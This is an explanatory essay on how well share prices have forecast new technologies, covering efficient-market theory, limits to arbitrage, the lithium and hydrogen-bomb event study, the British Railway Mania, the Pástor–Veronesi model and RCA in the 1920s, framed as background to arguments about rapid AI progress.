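# Financial markets as forecasters of new technology: where prices judged well, where they misjudged, and what this means for betting against rapid AI progress

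## What a market price forecasts about a technology

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. When the company makes something new, such as locomotives in the 1840s or AI models today, its share price amounts to a forecast about the technology, made by people who lose money if they are wrong. Economists and investors have often read share prices this way. Some economists have recently applied similar reasoning to AI, arguing that very rapid progress is unlikely because market prices, especially long-term interest rates, show no sign that investors expect it.

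Market prices have a mixed record as forecasts of new technology. Judging that record takes some care, because a share price combines several forecasts into one number and can turn out badly wrong even if no one made a mistake.

### How a share price is built

Fundamental value is the present value of the profits that an asset's owners can expect to receive. To calculate it, an investor weights each possible outcome by its probability, then marks down money that arrives later at a yearly rate, the discount rate. That rate pays the investor for waiting and for bearing risk. If E[D₁] is the payout that owners can expect in one year, E[D₂] the payout in two years, and r the discount rate, the price should be

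P = E[D₁]/(1 + r) + E[D₂]/(1 + r)² + E[D₃]/(1 + r)³ + …

Suppose a young firm has a 5% chance of being worth $400 billion in ten years and will otherwise be worth nothing. It pays its owners nothing in the meantime. Its expected value in year ten is 0.05 × $400 billion, or $20 billion. At a discount rate of 8%, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 46 cents today (1/1.08¹⁰), so the firm is worth about $9.3 billion today.

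The $9.3 billion price was right, even though no outcome will match it. In 95% of cases the shares go to zero, and the price looks far too high in hindsight. In the other 5% the firm ends up worth 43 times what buyers paid (20 times, after allowing for ten years of 8% returns), and the price looks far too low. Even the results of a group of such firms are weak evidence of whether their prices were right. If their fates were independent, twenty of them would all fail about 36% of the time. The fates of firms in one new industry are usually correlated, which makes it even more likely that all twenty fail.

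A bubble is a steep rise in prices followed by a collapse. A sector full of firms like this one can therefore have a bubble without any mispricing, meaning without any price that was wrong given what people could know at the time.

The price can also move a good deal when nobody has learned anything about the technology, because it depends on the discount rate. The same firm is worth $12.3 billion at a discount rate of 5% but only $6.4 billion at 12%.

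### Why prices might be right

The main reason to expect real prices to come anywhere near this calculation is that investors can profit from errors. An investor with good reason to think the firm's chance is 10% values it at $18.5 billion and can buy shares at half that valuation. Buying pushes the price up and remains profitable until the gap closes. An investor who puts the chance at 1% can instead sell short, which means selling a borrowed share in the hope of buying it back for less. In *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, Cochrane and Moskowitz treat accurate prices as the natural result of this competition, provided newcomers can enter the market fairly freely and information is cheap.

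The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect the available information, so no one can reliably beat the market by using it. The Chicago economist Eugene Fama gave the classic definition in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970). In a 1991 sequel with the same title, he called the extreme version surely false, since research and trading both cost money. He preferred a weaker version, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on the rest would cost more than it earns.

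The efficient market hypothesis has a good deal of evidence behind it. Cochrane and Moskowitz report that trading rules and market newsletters have essentially no power beyond luck to forecast share prices, and that professional fund managers, to a large extent, do no better than chance. They also point out that the hypothesis is narrow enough that even a large crash does not refute it, so long as nobody could have predicted the crash. An efficient price is hard to beat, but the forecast it implies can still turn out to be wrong.

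### What stops investors from correcting a price

The extreme version contradicts itself, because if prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody would pay for research, and then prices would reflect none of it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this problem. Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. They can pay a fee to learn part of the risky asset's return, but nobody can learn the rest. Those who pay buy when their news is good, which raises the price, so the others can learn something from the price for free. Random changes in the asset's supply also move the price, so the others can't infer the news exactly. More traders pay the fee until those who pay do no better, after the fee, than those who don't. At that point the price reflects some of the information but never all of it.

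In this model, the price carries less information as the fee goes up. Research on new technology is expensive because it takes rare skills and a lot of time to work out whether a railway line will ever pay, or whether a laboratory result will work in a factory. One would therefore expect prices to contain less of what a diligent expert could find out about a new technology.

An investor who knows the right price may still be unable to bet on it safely. In textbook arbitrage, a trader buys an asset where it is cheap, sells the same asset where it is expensive, and keeps the difference, with no capital and no risk. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that almost no real trade works this way. Their example uses two futures contracts on the same German government bond, one trading at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London,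 sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If both prices move to 242,500, the trader makes 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, that exchange demands another 5,000 marks at once. A trader who cannot find the money has to close the position at a loss, even though the two prices will eventually meet.

The trouble gets worse when traders manage other people's money, as most do. Clients see only the losses and cannot easily tell a bad bet from a good one whose price has moved further from its true value, so they withdraw their money just when the expected profit is largest. Shleifer and Vishny describe this happening with American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many bargain-hunting funds bought as prices fell, but prices kept falling. The funds lost most of their clients' money and had to sell, which pushed prices lower still. Bank shares then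 recovered strongly, but many of the funds had already sold.

Economists call these costs and risks the limits to arbitrage. They restrict arbitrage more in shares than in bonds, whose payments are nearly certain, and especially in shares of young technology firms, whose profits are hard to predict and may not become clear for a decade. Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, multiplies both gains and losses, so it shortens the time an investor can keep a losing position. Short sellers face the most risk because a share price can rise without limit, and their losses rise with it.

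Researchers still disagree about how much all this matters in practice. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* documents investors with little capital who spent heavily on finding overvalued companies, published their evidence and profited as the prices fell. They published to persuade other shareholders to sell, so they did not have to wait for prices to correct on their own. This tactic suits companies that are hiding something, such as false accounts. It is harder to see what evidence would prove that a technology will take fifteen years to pay off when everyone expects five, and in the late 1990s well-informed investors failed to correct the prices of internet shares.

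### What society gains and what shareholders keep

The $400 billion in the example is money for the firm's owners. It can be a small part of the technology's total value, since most of the benefit may reach customers as lower prices and better goods.

In a 2004 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), summarised in the bureau's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus tried to measure how the gains from innovation are split between innovators and their customers. The paper uses aggregate figures for productivity, prices and profits in the American non-farm business economy between 1948 and 2001, rather than tracing individual inventions. When an innovation cuts the cost of making something, competition determines how much of the saving customers get, and the rest becomes profit above the normal return on capital. The innovator's total share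 depends on how much of the gain it keeps at first and how quickly imitators erode that profit. Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially keep about 7% and that this erodes by about 20% a year, which leaves them with roughly 2% of the total gain.

Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society forever, and the innovator keeps $7 of that in the first year and 20% less each year after. At a discount rate of 9%, the innovator's share has a present value of about $26, compared with about $1,210 for society as a whole.

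Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a minuscule fraction of the gains. The 2% figure is an average over a whole economy and half a century, so it can't be assumed to hold for a single firm. A strong patent or a dominant position can let one company keep far more, and even 2% of a large enough gain is a lot of money. But the estimate gives a reason to doubt any argument that shares are cheap simply because a technology will change the world. NBER suggests that investors in the internet boom may have reasoned this way, overestimating how much of the gain the new firms could keep.

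Solar power shows how far a technology's growth can diverge from the profits of the companies that make it. The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2010 and passed 1,000 gigawatts in 2022, while the price of a panel fell by roughly nine-tenths over the 2010s. An investor who foresaw this in 2010 could easily have lost everything by buying shares in solar manufacturers. Evergreen Solar, an American manufacturer, went bankrupt in 2011. Q-Cells of Germany, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012. The main subsidiary of Suntech, a Chinese company that had been the largest panel maker, followed in 2013. The price cuts that helped solar power spread also destroyed these firms' profit margins. Very low share prices for these companies in 2010 would have been an excellent forecast of their profits, but anyone who took them as a forecast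 of solar power's growth would have been badly wrong.

### The hydrogen bomb and the price of lithium

Share prices can nonetheless reveal technical facts, including some that a government is trying to keep secret. The best-known example comes from Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the American military. In the early 1950s, he and other economists there wondered which metal was the essential ingredient of the new hydrogen bomb. The physicists would not tell them, so Alchian looked up the producers of the candidate metals in a government yearbook and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America's price had shot up while the others had hardly moved, and lithium was in fact the ingredient. Alchian circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", but RAND's management made him withdraw it within days.

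The memorandum is lost, but *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructs the exercise from prices in old newspapers. It is an event study, which compares how prices move around a dated piece of news with how they usually move. The event was Castle Bravo, the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel, on March 1, 1954. The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force.

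| Company | Metal | Price change, March 1954 | Price change, all of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation of America | Lithium | +28% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | −5% | +64% |
| American Smelting & Refining | Thallium | +15% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | +20% | +62% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | (30 large companies) | +2% | +43% |

The story is somewhat exaggerated, however. Alchian remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. In Newhard's data they ended 1953 at $5.125, slightly below where they had begun the year, and did not reach $13 until three weeks after the test. The use of lithium was not a complete secret, either. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs. On January 28, 1954, *The Wall Street Journal* called it the key to a new top-secret bomb and named Lithium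 Corporation as a producer, so some buyers may have got the idea from the newspaper.

Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested the late-1953 rise more formally. With January to July 1953 as the baseline for normal returns, Lithium Corporation's cumulative excess return became statistically significant in mid-November, which supports Alchian. But the weekly result is not significant at the usual 5% level if the baseline ends a month earlier, and if most of 1954 is added to the baseline, the result is not significant until late March 1954. Higher earnings could also explain the rise. On November 30 the company reported nine-month profits of $113,071, up from $16,446 a year before, and Struby thinks it conceivable that people who knew this in advance were already buying.

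The remaining evidence is still impressive. Investors bid up Lithium Corporation's shares before the public knew what Castle Bravo had tested, and they were right, since the company's sales rose from $2.3 million in 1953 to $12.2 million in 1956. But the conditions were unusually favorable. A random guess among the four candidates had a one in four chance of picking lithium, and the company was small and depended on a single metal. Newhard left DuPont and Westinghouse out of the study because they were too large and diversified for bomb materials to move their shares. A technical fact can show up clearly in a share price only if some listed company's profits depend heavily on it.

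### Why nobody can test efficiency alone

To say that a price was wrong, one needs to know the right price, which has to come from a model of how investors value risk and delay. If the actual price differs from the model's, either investors misused their information or the model is bad, so every test of market efficiency is also a test of the model. Fama named this the joint hypothesis problem and considers it a more serious obstacle than the cost of information. In a conversation with Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, he said that nobody can tell him prices reflect all information without first taking a stance on what the price should be.

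The algebra makes the difficulty plain. In the modern form of the present-value formula, which Cochrane and Moskowitz set out, one adds up over every possible future s:

P = Σ π(s) × m(s) × x(s)

Here π(s) is the probability of that future, x(s) is what the share pays in it, and m(s) is the discount factor, the value today of one dollar in that future. A dollar is worth more in a future where investors are poor. The probability and the discount factor multiply each other, so an observer cannot separate them using the price alone. The firm's $9.3 billion price fits a 3.8% chance of success if the discount rate is 5%, a 5% chance if the rate is 8%, and a 7.2% chance if it is 12%.

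Event studies are the tests of market efficiency that depend least on the assumed discount rate. A rate of 8% a year is only about 0.03% a day, so an error in it hardly matters when a share jumps 10% on news. Fama considers event studies the most direct evidence on efficiency and finds that they mostly support it. But technology booms last for years, and over that time the discount rate matters a great deal. The economists Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers have also described a market in which prices drift far from fundamental value and return so slowly that daily movements look almost random, and tests on daily data would miss the error.

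Fama and Kenneth French looked for the long reversals that such drift would cause, and found them in three- to five-year American stock returns from 1926 to 1985. The pattern disappeared when they dropped the years before 1941. Sixty years contain only twelve separate five-year periods, so the data are weak evidence either way. Prices may absorb news within days and still be badly wrong over a decade.

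Cochrane and Moskowitz argue that calling a price irrational or a bubble is empty until the critic says which models of risk are plausible and shows that none of them can produce that price. This demand is fair, and critics can sometimes meet it. For example, no reasonable discount rate can justify a price that makes sense only if profits exceed the whole industry's likely sales. Cochrane and Moskowitz also accept that obstacles to short selling have led to clearly inefficient prices.

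### Four ways to be wrong

When a forecast fails, it helps to know which part was wrong. The 5% in the example could be a 25% chance that the technology succeeds multiplied by a 20% chance that, if it does, this firm wins. Buyers who pay $9.3 billion on those assumptions can make four different errors.

| Error about | Buyers assumed | The evidence supported | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology | 25% chance of success | 10% | $3.7 billion |
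| The timing | Payoff in 10 years | 20 years | $4.3 billion |
| The winning firms | 20% chance that this firm wins | 5% | $2.3 billion |
| The share of value that becomes profit | Winner worth $400 billion | $40 billion | $0.9 billion |

Each error can also be made in the opposite direction, leaving the shares too cheap. Only an error about the technology means that investors misjudged what it could do. Those who picked the wrong firm, or who expected the winner to keep more of the gains than competition allowed, may have understood the technology well, as many buyers of solar shares did. Even if everything else goes to plan, a ten-year delay cuts the value of the shares by more than half, and an investor who borrowed to buy them may go bankrupt well before the technology arrives.

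## British and American railways, 1830–1861

Britain had two railway booms within fifteen years. Investors who held on through the first did well, but shares bought at the height of the second lost more than half their value. American railroad shares also fell steeply in the 1850s, while the lines were taking over the country's transport.

### The first boom

The Liverpool and Manchester, the first modern passenger railway, opened in 1830, and from 1835 it paid its owners 9 to 10% a year. Other promoters hurried to copy it. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, counts about sixty more lines over the next decade, most of them proposed in 1836 and 1837.

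Investors paid for railway shares in instalments. The buyer of a £50 share might pay a £2 deposit. Once Parliament had approved the line and building had started, the company would issue a "call" for another £3 or £5 every few months until the holder had paid the full £50. Anyone who bought the share before then took over the duty to pay the remaining calls.

Share prices jumped in 1835 and 1836 and then fell back, but railway companies kept calling on shareholders for further payments through a financial panic, high interest rates and a depression. By January 1840, shareholders in a large group of principal lines, excluding the three with the best routes, had paid in £18.0 million for shares that the market valued at £14.9 million. Bristol and Exeter shares, on which the owners had paid £40, were worth £15. Some investors paid others to take their shares to escape future calls.

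In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010), a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, followed a single original share in the London and South Western Railway. By June 1835 its owner had paid in £10 and could have sold the share for £5.50. By the end of 1843, an owner who had met every call for further payment and taken up every offer of new shares had put in £95.50 and held shares worth £172. A year later, dividends were 9.7% of the money invested, while long-term government bonds yielded 3%. Most lines did less well, and few came near the 10 to 15% that promoters had promised, but investors as a group earned more than they could have elsewhere.

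Prices in the late 1830s therefore turned out too low, though it is hard to call them mistaken, since interest rates were high and nobody could be sure that half-built lines would pay. Investors who had ignored both the market and the sceptics were now visibly richer, and Odlyzko thinks this did much to cause the next boom. When *The Times* attacked the new railway schemes in 1845, a defender could reply that the old ones had been "triumphant successes".

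### The Railway Mania

Good harvests from 1842 to 1844 left people with money to invest, and government bonds paid little. The ten largest railways also raised their receipts by about 40% between 1843 and 1846 while adding only 25% to their mileage. Campbell's index of established railway shares rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 on August 8, 1845. Over the same period an index of other large companies reached only 1,158.

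High prices led to many new schemes. Parliament approved 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in service when this began.

Subscribers to a new line now usually paid a 10% deposit and received scrip, a certificate that they could exchange for shares if Parliament approved the company. Scrip worked like leverage. A subscriber might pay £5 on a £50 share. If investors then expected the fully paid share to be worth £55, the scrip would be worth about £10, so a 10% rise would double the subscriber's money. If they expected it to be worth £45, the scrip would be worth nothing, and the subscriber might still have to pay the other £45. Most of the profit went to people who subscribed before a company's shares were listed and who sold soon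 after. Later buyers of shares in new railways earned about the same returns as buyers of shares in old ones.

The market turned in autumn 1845. Newspapers first reported potato blight in Ireland in September, the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 2.5% to 3.5% in October and November, and promoters rushed to submit their plans by Parliament's deadline of November 30. By the end of November, established railway shares had fallen 18% from their peak. They then held steady through 1846 and began a long slide in January 1847. Calls for capital peaked that year, when railway building cost £44 million, about 7% of Britain's GDP, during a severe commercial crisis. The best-known index of railway shares fell from 167.9 in summer 1845 to 60.5 at the end of 1849, a loss of 64%. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York and North Midland Railway, originally priced at £50, had once reached £120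 but were down to £20 by the end of 1849.

### Why returns fell as the network grew

Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, gives the figures in the first four columns below. The last column divides yearly revenue by construction cost.

| Year | Miles in service | Construction cost per mile | Revenue per mile | Revenue as share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 2,240 | £35,700 | £3,280 | 9.2% |
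| 1845 | 2,536 | £35,000 | £3,470 | 9.9% |
| 1846 | 3,142 | £31,800 | £3,300 | 10.4% |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £31,700 | £2,870 | 9.1% |
| 1848 | 5,127 | £34,200 | £2,560 | 7.5% |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £35,200 | £2,100 | 6.0% |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £35,200 | £2,080 | 5.9% |
| 1851 | 6,890 | £35,100 | £2,220 | 6.3% |

Total revenue still grew, from about £8.8 million in 1845 to £13.8 million in 1850. But the industry needed 4,085 extra miles to earn the extra £5 million, which comes to roughly £1,200 for each new mile, about a third of what a mile had earned in 1845. A new mile cost about £35,000, so it brought in 3.4% of its cost each year before the company had paid for any coal or wages. Government bonds paid nearly as much with no running costs at all. (Other revenue figures in *Collective hallucinations* start lower and fall less, from 6.9% of invested capital in 1845 to 4.8% in 1848, but they tell much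 the same story.)

Promoters had told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and earn £2,000. Costs were usually 50 to 100% higher, and revenue on the new lines was mostly between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile. In one of the worse cases, the East Anglian Railway's promoters told Parliament that 87 miles of line would cost £764,400 and make a yearly profit of £58,506, a return of 7.7%. By the end of 1848 the company had spent £1,247,382 on 68 miles. Its revenue in 1855 was £46,694, and ordinary shareholders still received no dividend.

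Companies that had been profitable before the Mania also suffered, because they built or bought branches to keep out competitors. A committee of inquiry found in 1849 that the parts of the York and North Midland authorised before the Mania were yielding 7.0%, while those authorised in 1845 yielded 0.6% and those authorised in 1846 less than 0.1%. Established railways' average dividend rose from 4.4% of paid-in capital at the start of 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

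Promoters also misunderstood where the traffic would come from. Nearly everyone believed that a railway made its money by connecting big cities, so companies laid "direct" lines that bypassed the towns in between. The science writer Dionysius Lardner pointed out in 1846 that most railways depended mainly on short local journeys. The resulting network was wasteful. *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual* (Odlyzko, 2016) discusses the economist Mark Casson's design for a network that could have given Britain the same service in 1914 with 13,000 miles of line instead of 20,000, at about three-quarters of the construction cost.

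Returns were poor because the lines cost too much to build and carried too little traffic. Many people at the time blamed fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who ran several large companies and falsified their accounts. Odlyzko considers fraud secondary. Creative accounting only hid the poor returns for a while, and construction costs didn't fall even after the crash, when shareholders had begun to hire professional auditors.

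### Could investors have known?

Everyone agrees that investors' long-term forecasts were badly wrong. The dispute is over whether they had the means to make better ones.

Odlyzko argues in *Collective hallucinations* that investors had enough information to see that their hopes for railway revenue were unrealistic, and that the market was therefore inefficient. Enthusiasts expected the network to reach 20,000 to 30,000 miles by the early 1850s. Promoters promised annual revenue of £2,000 a mile, and many investors apparently hoped for £3,000. Total revenue would be about £60 million a year with either 30,000 miles at £2,000 or 20,000 miles at £3,000. That was ten times what British railways earned in 1845, and more than a tenth of GDP. Nobody in 1845 had GDP figures, but newspapers reported the government's tax receipts every quarter, and £60 million was about what the whole nation paid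 in taxes, which people already found barely tolerable. Railways earned £15 million in 1852.

Investors also had a method for forecasting revenue. In the 1830s, railway companies hired "traffic takers" to count the traffic on existing roads and canals, and the revenue forecasts based on these counts proved remarkably accurate. The method failed badly in the 1840s, but Odlyzko argues that anyone who had looked closely at how it worked and at its earlier results would have seen that the new lines could not be profitable.

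During the Railway Mania, very few critics or enthusiasts asked whether there would be enough passengers and freight once the lines were open. *The Times* and *The Economist* warned that Britain could not afford to build so many railways at once, and enthusiasts replied that the country had spent more than £100 million in a single year fighting Napoleon.

Parts of this argument are open to question. The £60 million is Odlyzko's reconstruction, and it includes schemes that were competing with one another. A subscriber could sensibly have backed one line in the hope that Parliament would reject its rivals. Odlyzko's 2016 paper also shows that few people, even among engineers, had the right ideas about traffic and economic growth, so hardly anyone knew how to interpret the figures that were public. The enthusiasts were right about the technology. By 1905 railways in Britain and Ireland were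 earning £109 million a year, about 6% of GDP, and the British network later reached about 24,000 miles. Investors had mainly misjudged how soon the demand would come, what the lines would cost to build and how much of the benefit shareholders would keep in the face of competition.

Campbell defends the investors, up to a point. For each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, Campbell compared the dividend yields of established railways with those of 22 large companies in other industries. A low yield means that buyers are paying a high price for each pound of dividends. After allowing for differences in size and risk, railways look significantly overpriced in 80 weeks. But fast-growing dividends justify a high price, and once Campbell also allows for how dividends actually grew over the following two years, the 80 weeks fall to none. If the calculation includes six years of later growth, overpricing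 reappears in 41 weeks. (An earlier version with a slightly different sample, Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, found 68 weeks of overpricing without later growth and 4 with several years of it.)

Individual railways show the same pattern. The lines with the highest prices relative to their dividends raised their dividends faster over the next two years, but tended to have worse dividend growth in the fourth and fifth years. Campbell calls this "myopic rationality", meaning that investors forecast the near future well and priced railways consistently with other shares, but could not forecast further ahead. Most lines had begun paying dividends only in 1840, so investors had little history to use, and few people could have predicted the blight or the crisis of 1847.

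This shows that there was a limit to what investors would pay for a railway share, but not that the prices were reasonable. At a discount rate of 4%, the first two years of dividends make up only about 7.5% of the value of a share that pays the same dividend forever, so an investor who forecasts those two years well and the rest badly has misjudged most of the share's value. Campbell's test also covers only established lines that paid dividends, while Odlyzko is mainly concerned with new ones. Campbell can show only that the new lines sold for less, relative to the capital invested in them, than the established lines did.

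Overbuilding was also easier to foresee than the blight. Campbell suggests that prices fell in late 1845 because investors had realised how many lines were coming. But Parliament approved a record 4,538 miles during 1846, and established railway shares barely moved that year. Odlyzko is more convincing on this point, since investors were slow to act on information that anyone could have read in a newspaper.

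### Who bought the shares

*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) uses lists of subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846, with each person's occupation, address and investments. Merchants supplied 30.7% of the capital, and gentlemen, nobles and military officers supplied 34.3%. The top 1% of subscribers put up nearly a third of the money. Women and clergymen together supplied 1.2%, and the working classes about 0.1%, contrary to the usual story that widows, clergymen and other naive investors inflated the Mania.

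Many railway subscribers had bought shares before. At least 31% of Scottish subscribers also owned shares in Scottish banks, and they provided 44% of the Scottish money. Insiders invested too, and were not simply exploiting outsiders. Directors of established railways supplied 15% of the capital. Members of the committees that promoted new lines did no better than other subscribers on the first day of trading, and they tended to choose lines that did worse in the long run.

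The lists have gaps. The 1846 list, which covers the height of the boom, omits anyone who subscribed less than £2,000, and subscribers could sell their scrip to less experienced buyers. Shareholder records of the Great Western Railway, one of the large established lines, suggest that some did. Merchants there were more likely to have sold in time, while women and inexperienced investors were more likely to have bought late and lost money. Even so, most of the capital for the new lines clearly came from people who knew business well. This fits Odlyzko's account as easily as Campbell's, because Odlyzko's examples of people who got it wrong include Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill.

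### A boom and bust without a mistake

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) offers an explanation in which investors make no mistakes. Its model has a single investor, representing all investors, who wants to be as rich as possible at a fixed final date without taking too much risk. At first, every firm uses the old technology. Then a new one appears that would change the economy's average productivity by an unknown amount, ψ, if every firm adopted it. The investor's first estimate of ψ is zero, give or take about 4 percentage points a year.

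A few small firms try the technology. They are too small to affect the investor's wealth, but their results gradually reveal more about ψ. After eight years the investor decides whether to convert the whole economy, which uses up 10% of its capital and is irreversible. Converting makes sense only if the estimate of ψ is higher than

−log(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

Here κ is the share of capital that conversion uses up, γ is the investor's dislike of risk, σ² is the remaining uncertainty about ψ, measured as a variance, and A is a number that grows with the time left to use the technology. With the paper's standard values, the threshold is about 3.9 percentage points a year. Only about 0.6 percentage points of this covers the cost of converting, and the rest makes up for the risk. About 2% of new technologies pass the threshold.

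While adoption is still unlikely, uncertainty makes the small firms' shares more valuable because growth compounds. A firm that is equally likely to grow by 0% or 20% a year for ten years will end up, on average, 3.6 times its present size, while one certain to grow by 10% a year will be only 2.6 times as large. The investor has almost no wealth in these firms, so doesn't need to worry about the risk.

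As adoption becomes likely, the same uncertainty turns into a risk to the whole economy. If everyone converts and the technology disappoints, the shares will pay badly just when the investor is poor and needs the money most. The investor therefore marks down their future profits at a higher discount rate. In the formula for the logarithm of a small firm's price relative to its capital, the term for uncertainty is

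- ½A²σ² if the economy does not adopt the technology
- (½ − γ)A²σ² if it does

The paper sets γ at 4, so adoption changes the multiplier on uncertainty from +½ to −3½.

Good news about the technology then raises expected profits, but it also makes adoption more likely, which raises the discount rate and pushes share prices down. Early on, the effect on profits is stronger and the shares rise. Later, the effect on the discount rate is stronger, and the shares fall even though the technology looks better than ever. Shares in the old firms also fall, but less steeply.

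The investor never expects this fall. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of their economy, and across all of them shares earned on average what the investor had expected. The boom and bust appear only if one selects the histories in which the technology was widely adopted, as people do when they study past technological revolutions. In those histories, the fall from peak to trough took about five years on average. The pattern was stronger when the technology was initially more uncertain or adoption was faster.

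In a variant of the model, workers and consumers eventually receive all the gains from the technology. Prices still rise and fall, but less sharply unless other assumptions also change.

### How the model fits the evidence

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American railroads from 1830 to 1861 and on internet shares from 1992 to 2005. In the 1830s and 1840s, it was far from clear that railroads would beat canals, steamboats and wagons in America. The network then grew from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860, and the first railroad bridge over the Mississippi opened the way west in 1856. Pástor and Veronesi date large-scale adoption to about 1857. For the internet, they use the Nasdaq index to represent the new technology and shares on the New York and American exchanges to represent the old economy, and they date adoption to 2002.

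The main test concerns beta, which measures how far a group of shares tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1%.

| The model predicts | American railroads | Internet shares |
|---|---|---|
| New-technology shares fall further than others | Down 58% from June 1853 to October 1857; other shares down 34% | Quadrupled from 1996 to March 2000, then lost the whole gain by October 2002; other shares moved much less |
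| Beta climbs until adoption | About 0.2 in 1850, 1.8 in 1856 | 1.0 in 1997, 2.0 in mid-2002 |
| Prices swing more as adoption nears | Yearly volatility jumped to 33.5% in 1857; other shares 23.1% | Yearly volatility rose from 11% in 1995 to 47% in 2002; other shares from 8% to 21% |
| Productivity rises after adoption | Output per farm worker grew faster in the 1860s than in any other decade of the century | Productivity growth rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 |

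The rise in beta is the best evidence for the model, because theories based on investor irrationality give no particular reason to expect it. But the railroad data are sparse. Each estimate of beta uses only 36 monthly returns, and no month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railroads. A banking panic also hit in 1857, although Pástor and Veronesi point out that share prices had started falling earlier.

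The adoption dates are a bigger weakness, since the two economists choose them partly based on when prices and beta behaved as the model predicts. They acknowledge that they are testing the model and the date together. The date is especially hard to accept for the internet. The number of web servers had grown from about 23,000 in mid-1995 to 30 million in mid-2001, so few investors can still have doubted in 2002 that the technology would catch on.

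Pástor and Veronesi also cite tests by other researchers. One looked at 252 traditional firms that launched commercial websites. Those that launched before March 2000 mostly took on firm-specific risk, while those that launched later took on more market-wide risk, as the model implies. Another study examined industry booms from 1972 to 2004 and found strong support for the model in competitive industries but not in concentrated ones. A third found that drug and biotechnology firms with more innovation and more firm-specific risk had higher price-to-earnings ratios.

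Campbell found that the British Railway Mania fits Pástor and Veronesi's model much less well. In the model, volatility and beta should both peak when new-technology shares hit bottom, which in Britain happened in April 1850. But volatility peaked in 1845 and 1848. Beta against non-railway shares, the measure Pástor and Veronesi use, averaged about 2.5 in 1845 and only 0.6 in 1850. Beta is highest in 1850 if the market index includes railways, but by then railways made up so much of the index that the calculation partly compares them with themselves.

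Dividends are an even bigger problem for the model, which attributes the crash to a higher discount rate. British railway shares ended up lower mainly because the railways were paying smaller dividends. If a higher discount rate had been the main cause, investors would have paid much less for each pound of dividends after the crash. But established railways that paid dividends yielded an average of 3.15% at the peak in August 1845 and 3.65% at the end of 1850. Yields were higher at the end of 1848, at 6.75%, but investors may have expected dividend cuts, as dividends fell by more than 30% a year over the next two years.

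Overbuilding was a large part of the reason the railways paid less. In Britain, shareholders tripled the network within a few years, and the new lines used up the profits that had made the old ones worth buying. Pástor and Veronesi say their model cannot explain heavy investment in a new technology, because the firms that try it out in the model are negligibly small. They accept that irrational investors may have played a part in such cases.

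## Radio, electricity and the value of patents from the 1920s

Just over a third of American homes had electricity in 1920, and about two-thirds had it by 1930. Radio spread even faster. According to Taylor's *RCA and the Roaring Twenties*, the United States had 5 broadcasting stations in 1921 and 556 in 1923, and yearly sales of radio equipment rose from $60 million in 1922 to $843 million in 1929. Investors associated this boom most with shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), and those who bought them at the peak lost nearly everything. However, patent records suggest that investors in the same decade could tell good inventions from poor ones.

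### The Radio Corporation of America

General Electric organised RCA in 1919, which took over the American stations of the Marconi wireless business. RCA sold radio sets made by General Electric and Westinghouse, collected royalties on patents that other manufacturers needed, and in 1926 formed the National Broadcasting Company.

In Taylor's data, an RCA share cost less than $6 in 1921 and reached $420 in 1928. The company split each share into five in March 1929, and the new shares peaked at $114.75 that September. That equals about $574 before the split, a rise of nearly a hundredfold in eight years. By May 1932 the new shares had fallen to $2.50. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 89% in the same crash, so $100 invested at the peak shrank to $11 in the Dow and about $2 in RCA.

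Buyers at the peak were paying for profits far in the future. RCA had never paid a dividend on its common shares (*Annual Report of the Radio Corporation of America for the year 1929*). *More Lessons Of History* (Shread, 2001) says the shares traded at 72 times earnings at the peak. That ratio fits RCA's 1929 earnings of $1.59 a share, which nobody could know in September. On the previous year's earnings, the equivalent of $3.20 a share, the ratio was 36.

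The figures below come from RCA's reports for 1929 and 1931 and from the *Radio Annual* (1938), a trade yearbook. The 1937 figures are early estimates.

| Year | Gross income | Net profit | Earnings per common share | Highest share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | $182.1 million | $15.9 million | $1.59 | $114.75 |
| 1931 | $102.6 million | $0.8 million | −$0.34 | $27.50 |
| 1936 | $101.2 million | $6.2 million | $0.21 | $14.25 |
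| 1937 | $112.7 million | $9.0 million | $0.41 | $12.75 |

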